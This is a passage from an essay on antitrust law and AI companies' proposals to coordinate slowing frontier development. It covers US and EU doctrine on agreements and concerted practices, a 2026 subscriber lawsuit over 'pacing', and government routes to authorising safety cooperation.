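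That is tacit coordination in the loose sense, and the Court treated it as an alternative to agreement. In an earlier case, *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Court had required "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", which is closer to Gilbert's joint commitment than to matching expectations.

### Plus factors

Plaintiffs can rarely produce a written agreement, so they look for "plus factors", which are circumstances that make an agreement more likely than independent action. Courts have no fixed list. The table applies some common factors to AI companies.

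| Plus factor | If companies slow down together | If companies speed up together |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts against its own interest unless the others do the same | Often, because a company that slows alone may lose customers | Rarely, because a company that speeds up alone may gain them |
| A sharp break with past practice | Yes | No |
| Communication between rivals | Public statements, and possibly meetings on safety | Not needed, since launches are public |
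| No convincing independent reason | Depends on whether each company had its own safety problem | Ordinary competition is a reason |

The first factor is limited evidence of a secret agreement because it is also consistent with tacit coordination. A company in a market with few sellers may lose by raising its price alone even if nobody has conspired. For this reason, a federal appeals court in a 2004 case about flat glass gave more weight to evidence that the companies had actually communicated an agreement.

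### Turner and Posner

The law professor Donald Turner defended the narrow definition in *The Definition of Agreement Under the Sherman Act* (1962). A company with few competitors has to consider how they will respond to its prices, just as it considers its costs. Turner saw this as ordinary rational behaviour and thought that calling it an agreement would leave courts without a sensible remedy. A judge can order executives to stop meeting, but can hardly order them to set prices as if their rivals would not react.

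In *Oligopoly and the Antitrust Laws* (1969), Richard Posner argued that having few sellers makes high prices possible but does not force anyone to charge them. In his view, a seller that raises its price makes a kind of offer, and its rivals accept by raising theirs. Posner thought courts could treat this as an agreement and punish it like any other cartel, which would give sellers a reason to stop.

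American courts have mostly sided with Turner. Posner eventually did too, at least as a judge applying existing law. In 2015 he ruled for four mobile phone companies that had raised text-message prices at about the same time, and wrote that tacit collusion does not violate section 1. He also asked how a seller could choose a lawful price if the law forbade tacit collusion, which was essentially Turner's objection.

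This dispute matters for the safety frameworks of AI companies. OpenAI, for example, has published the conditions under which it might lower its safeguards in response to a rival. If a company kept its safeguards because its rivals kept theirs, Turner would presumably see this as a rational response to them. On Posner's early view, a published policy like OpenAI's could be an offer that rivals accept by their conduct. Even then, a plaintiff would have to show that the resulting restraint harmed competition.

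### The European idea of a concerted practice

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits "concerted practices" as well as anticompetitive agreements. In *Dyestuffs* (1972), a case about manufacturers that had raised prices together three times, the European Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination short of an agreement, in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation.

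European competition law allows companies to adapt to what their rivals do or are likely to do, but it forbids contact that reduces their uncertainty about one another's future conduct. If a company learns a rival's plans at a meeting and stays in the market, European courts presume that it used the information, and a single meeting can be enough for that presumption. AI executives who discussed training schedules at a safety meeting could therefore face liability in Europe even if they promised one another nothing.

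Public announcements are harder to classify. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1993), producers announced their prices to customers every quarter, and the prices moved together. The Court held that parallel behaviour proves a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation, and it found one in the structure of the market.

### The suit over pacing

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they allege the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes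 the alleged agreement as public.

The plaintiffs rely mainly on Amodei's essay of 12 September and the approving replies that Altman, Musk and Hassabis posted that day. They also cite the passage on competitive pressure in the July statement by AI company employees.

They do not object to a company that decides on its own to slow down. According to Huamani, they also accept that companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, and may ask for an antitrust exemption. But they say companies may not take the "shortcut" of replacing individual accountability with collective restraint.

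The plaintiffs' strongest precedent is *Interstate Circuit*. Amodei proposed that companies act together, his rivals knew that the others had seen the proposal, and each had reason to fear slowing down alone. But the distributors in *Interstate Circuit* imposed specific terms that the Texas cinema manager had demanded, while the AI executives endorsed only a general direction. A judge could reasonably conclude that the executives had agreed on what was desirable but had not yet agreed to do anything.

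The July statement adds little to the case. Its signatories asked the government for help, and since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961) the Supreme Court has generally shielded rivals that lobby together from antitrust liability, even when they seek rules that would reduce competition.

Subscribers who want damages must also show a loss. An agreement can violate section 1 even if the companies never carry it out, but customers can't recover money for a slowdown that didn't happen. OpenAI and Google kept releasing models that autumn. Anthropic's delay in November was a decision by one company, which the plaintiffs say they accept.

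The potential liability is still large enough to worry executives. In an invented example, 10 million people pay $20 a month for a subscription, and an agreement makes their subscriptions 5 per cent less valuable for six months. The subscribers would lose $60 million. Federal law would triple this to $180 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies in the agreement.

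The claims were untested when news of the suit appeared, and no court was known to have ruled on them by early December 2026. *Twombly* will probably matter at the first serious hearing, when the companies can argue that the public statements do not plausibly amount to an agreement.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, could act even if nobody had accepted Amodei's proposal. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. The FTC used its own statute, under which private plaintiffs can't sue. Unlike Valassis's chief executive, Amodei asked for the government's permission in the same essay as his proposal.

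### The request for an exemption

Amodei's essay suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies could start work on safety without waiting for an exemption. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A waiver for safety conversations would not necessarily cover an agreement to slow development.

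Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). He was giving his personal opinion and noted that Trump would set AI policy. Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy".

Congress was divided over an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, because the companies could use it to stifle competition. Some critics outside government agreed with him. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*,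 call the request a ruse, though they also propose a structure for safety talks.

The White House accord does not exempt the companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their efforts to support prices. The Supreme Court said that such approval gives no immunity unless Congress has authorised it. The accord's regular meetings may be harmless if the companies discuss only how to test models, but Trump's signature would not protect a private agreement on how fast to build them.

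### How the government could authorise cooperation

The government has several ways to reduce the legal risk without passing a general exemption for AI companies.

| Route | Who decides | What companies gain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter or advisory opinion | Justice Department or FTC | A statement of whether the agency intends to act against them | Customers can still sue |
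| Registered joint research | The companies, by notifying both agencies | Review under the rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | Generally excludes limits on each member's separate research |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The president or a delegate, with the attorney general's approval | A defence against antitrust suits over conduct the agreement covers | Must serve national defence and restrict competition no more than necessary |
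| Exemption | Congress | Whatever immunity Congress grants | Companies could use a broad one for other purposes |
| Legal limit on speed | Congress or an authorised regulator | Each company obeys the law, so they need no agreement | The government has to choose and enforce the limit |

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, could also protect AI companies from antitrust liability if they coordinated a slowdown. But the president would have to treat reckless AI development as a threat to national defence, and Trump has usually said the opposite.

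Practitioners think the law already allows more cooperation than supporters of an exemption suggest. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that existing routes to cooperation offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

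Another U.S. Chamber of Commerce expert doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public. AI companies could reply that shared safety tests make their products better, which benefits competition. That defence fits a testing standard much better than a cap on research, since a cap works by restricting competition.

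### Why racing raises no similar claim

If several AI companies each double their research spending after a rival does, their customers get better products sooner. Section 1 exists partly to encourage such rivalry. Even an explicit promise to speed up would be hard to challenge in court, because a plaintiff would have to explain how it restrained trade. People who feared a catastrophe would have little chance under antitrust law, since the courts compensate only for injuries that come from reduced competition, and the shared hazard in Gan's model comes from too much competition.

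An agreement to slow innovation can be illegal even if prices do not change. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaner diesel exhausts than the law required. In both cases the alleged agreements held back technology that would have protected the public. AI companies that agreed to slow down would say they were protecting the public, but they would still have to explain why rivals should make that decision among themselves.

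The asymmetry applies to speed, but not to everything companies do while racing. If rivals agreed that none would test a model for more than a week, customers could argue that this stopped the companies from competing on safety. Companies can also lawfully slow down at the same time if each has its own reason or is responding to what the others have publicly done.

Antitrust law can nevertheless make a trust dilemma harder to escape. A company that wants assurance from its rivals would like to know their training plans, but exchanging those plans could become evidence of an agreement. Published findings from independent evaluators would give some of the same assurance without private talks between rivals. The law therefore probably makes mutual restraint slower and more awkward to arrange, though companies were already well into racing each other before anyone sued over the pace of development.

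### What a verdict would leave open

If the subscribers won, they would have shown that four companies more likely than not reached an illegal agreement in 2026, but not why the same companies had spent years racing. If a judge dismissed the suit under *Twombly*, the judge would have found only that the complaint did not make an agreement plausible. Neither result would show whether the companies would hold back if they trusted one another.

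Legal definitions also depend on what can be proved in court and what a judge can remedy. Turner rejected the wider meaning of agreement partly because he could not see what remedy a judge would order, but a philosopher can decide whether two racers are coordinating without proposing a remedy. A European court might find a concerted practice where an American court would find no agreement, even if the executives had the same expectations in both places.

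Antitrust law applies even less to armed forces. The Sherman Act does not bind the US government, and a contract to supply the Pentagon with software, though an agreement, is not normally a restraint of trade. If American and Chinese commanders each sped up AI development because they expected the other side to, no competition court would have a reason to ask whether they were coordinating.
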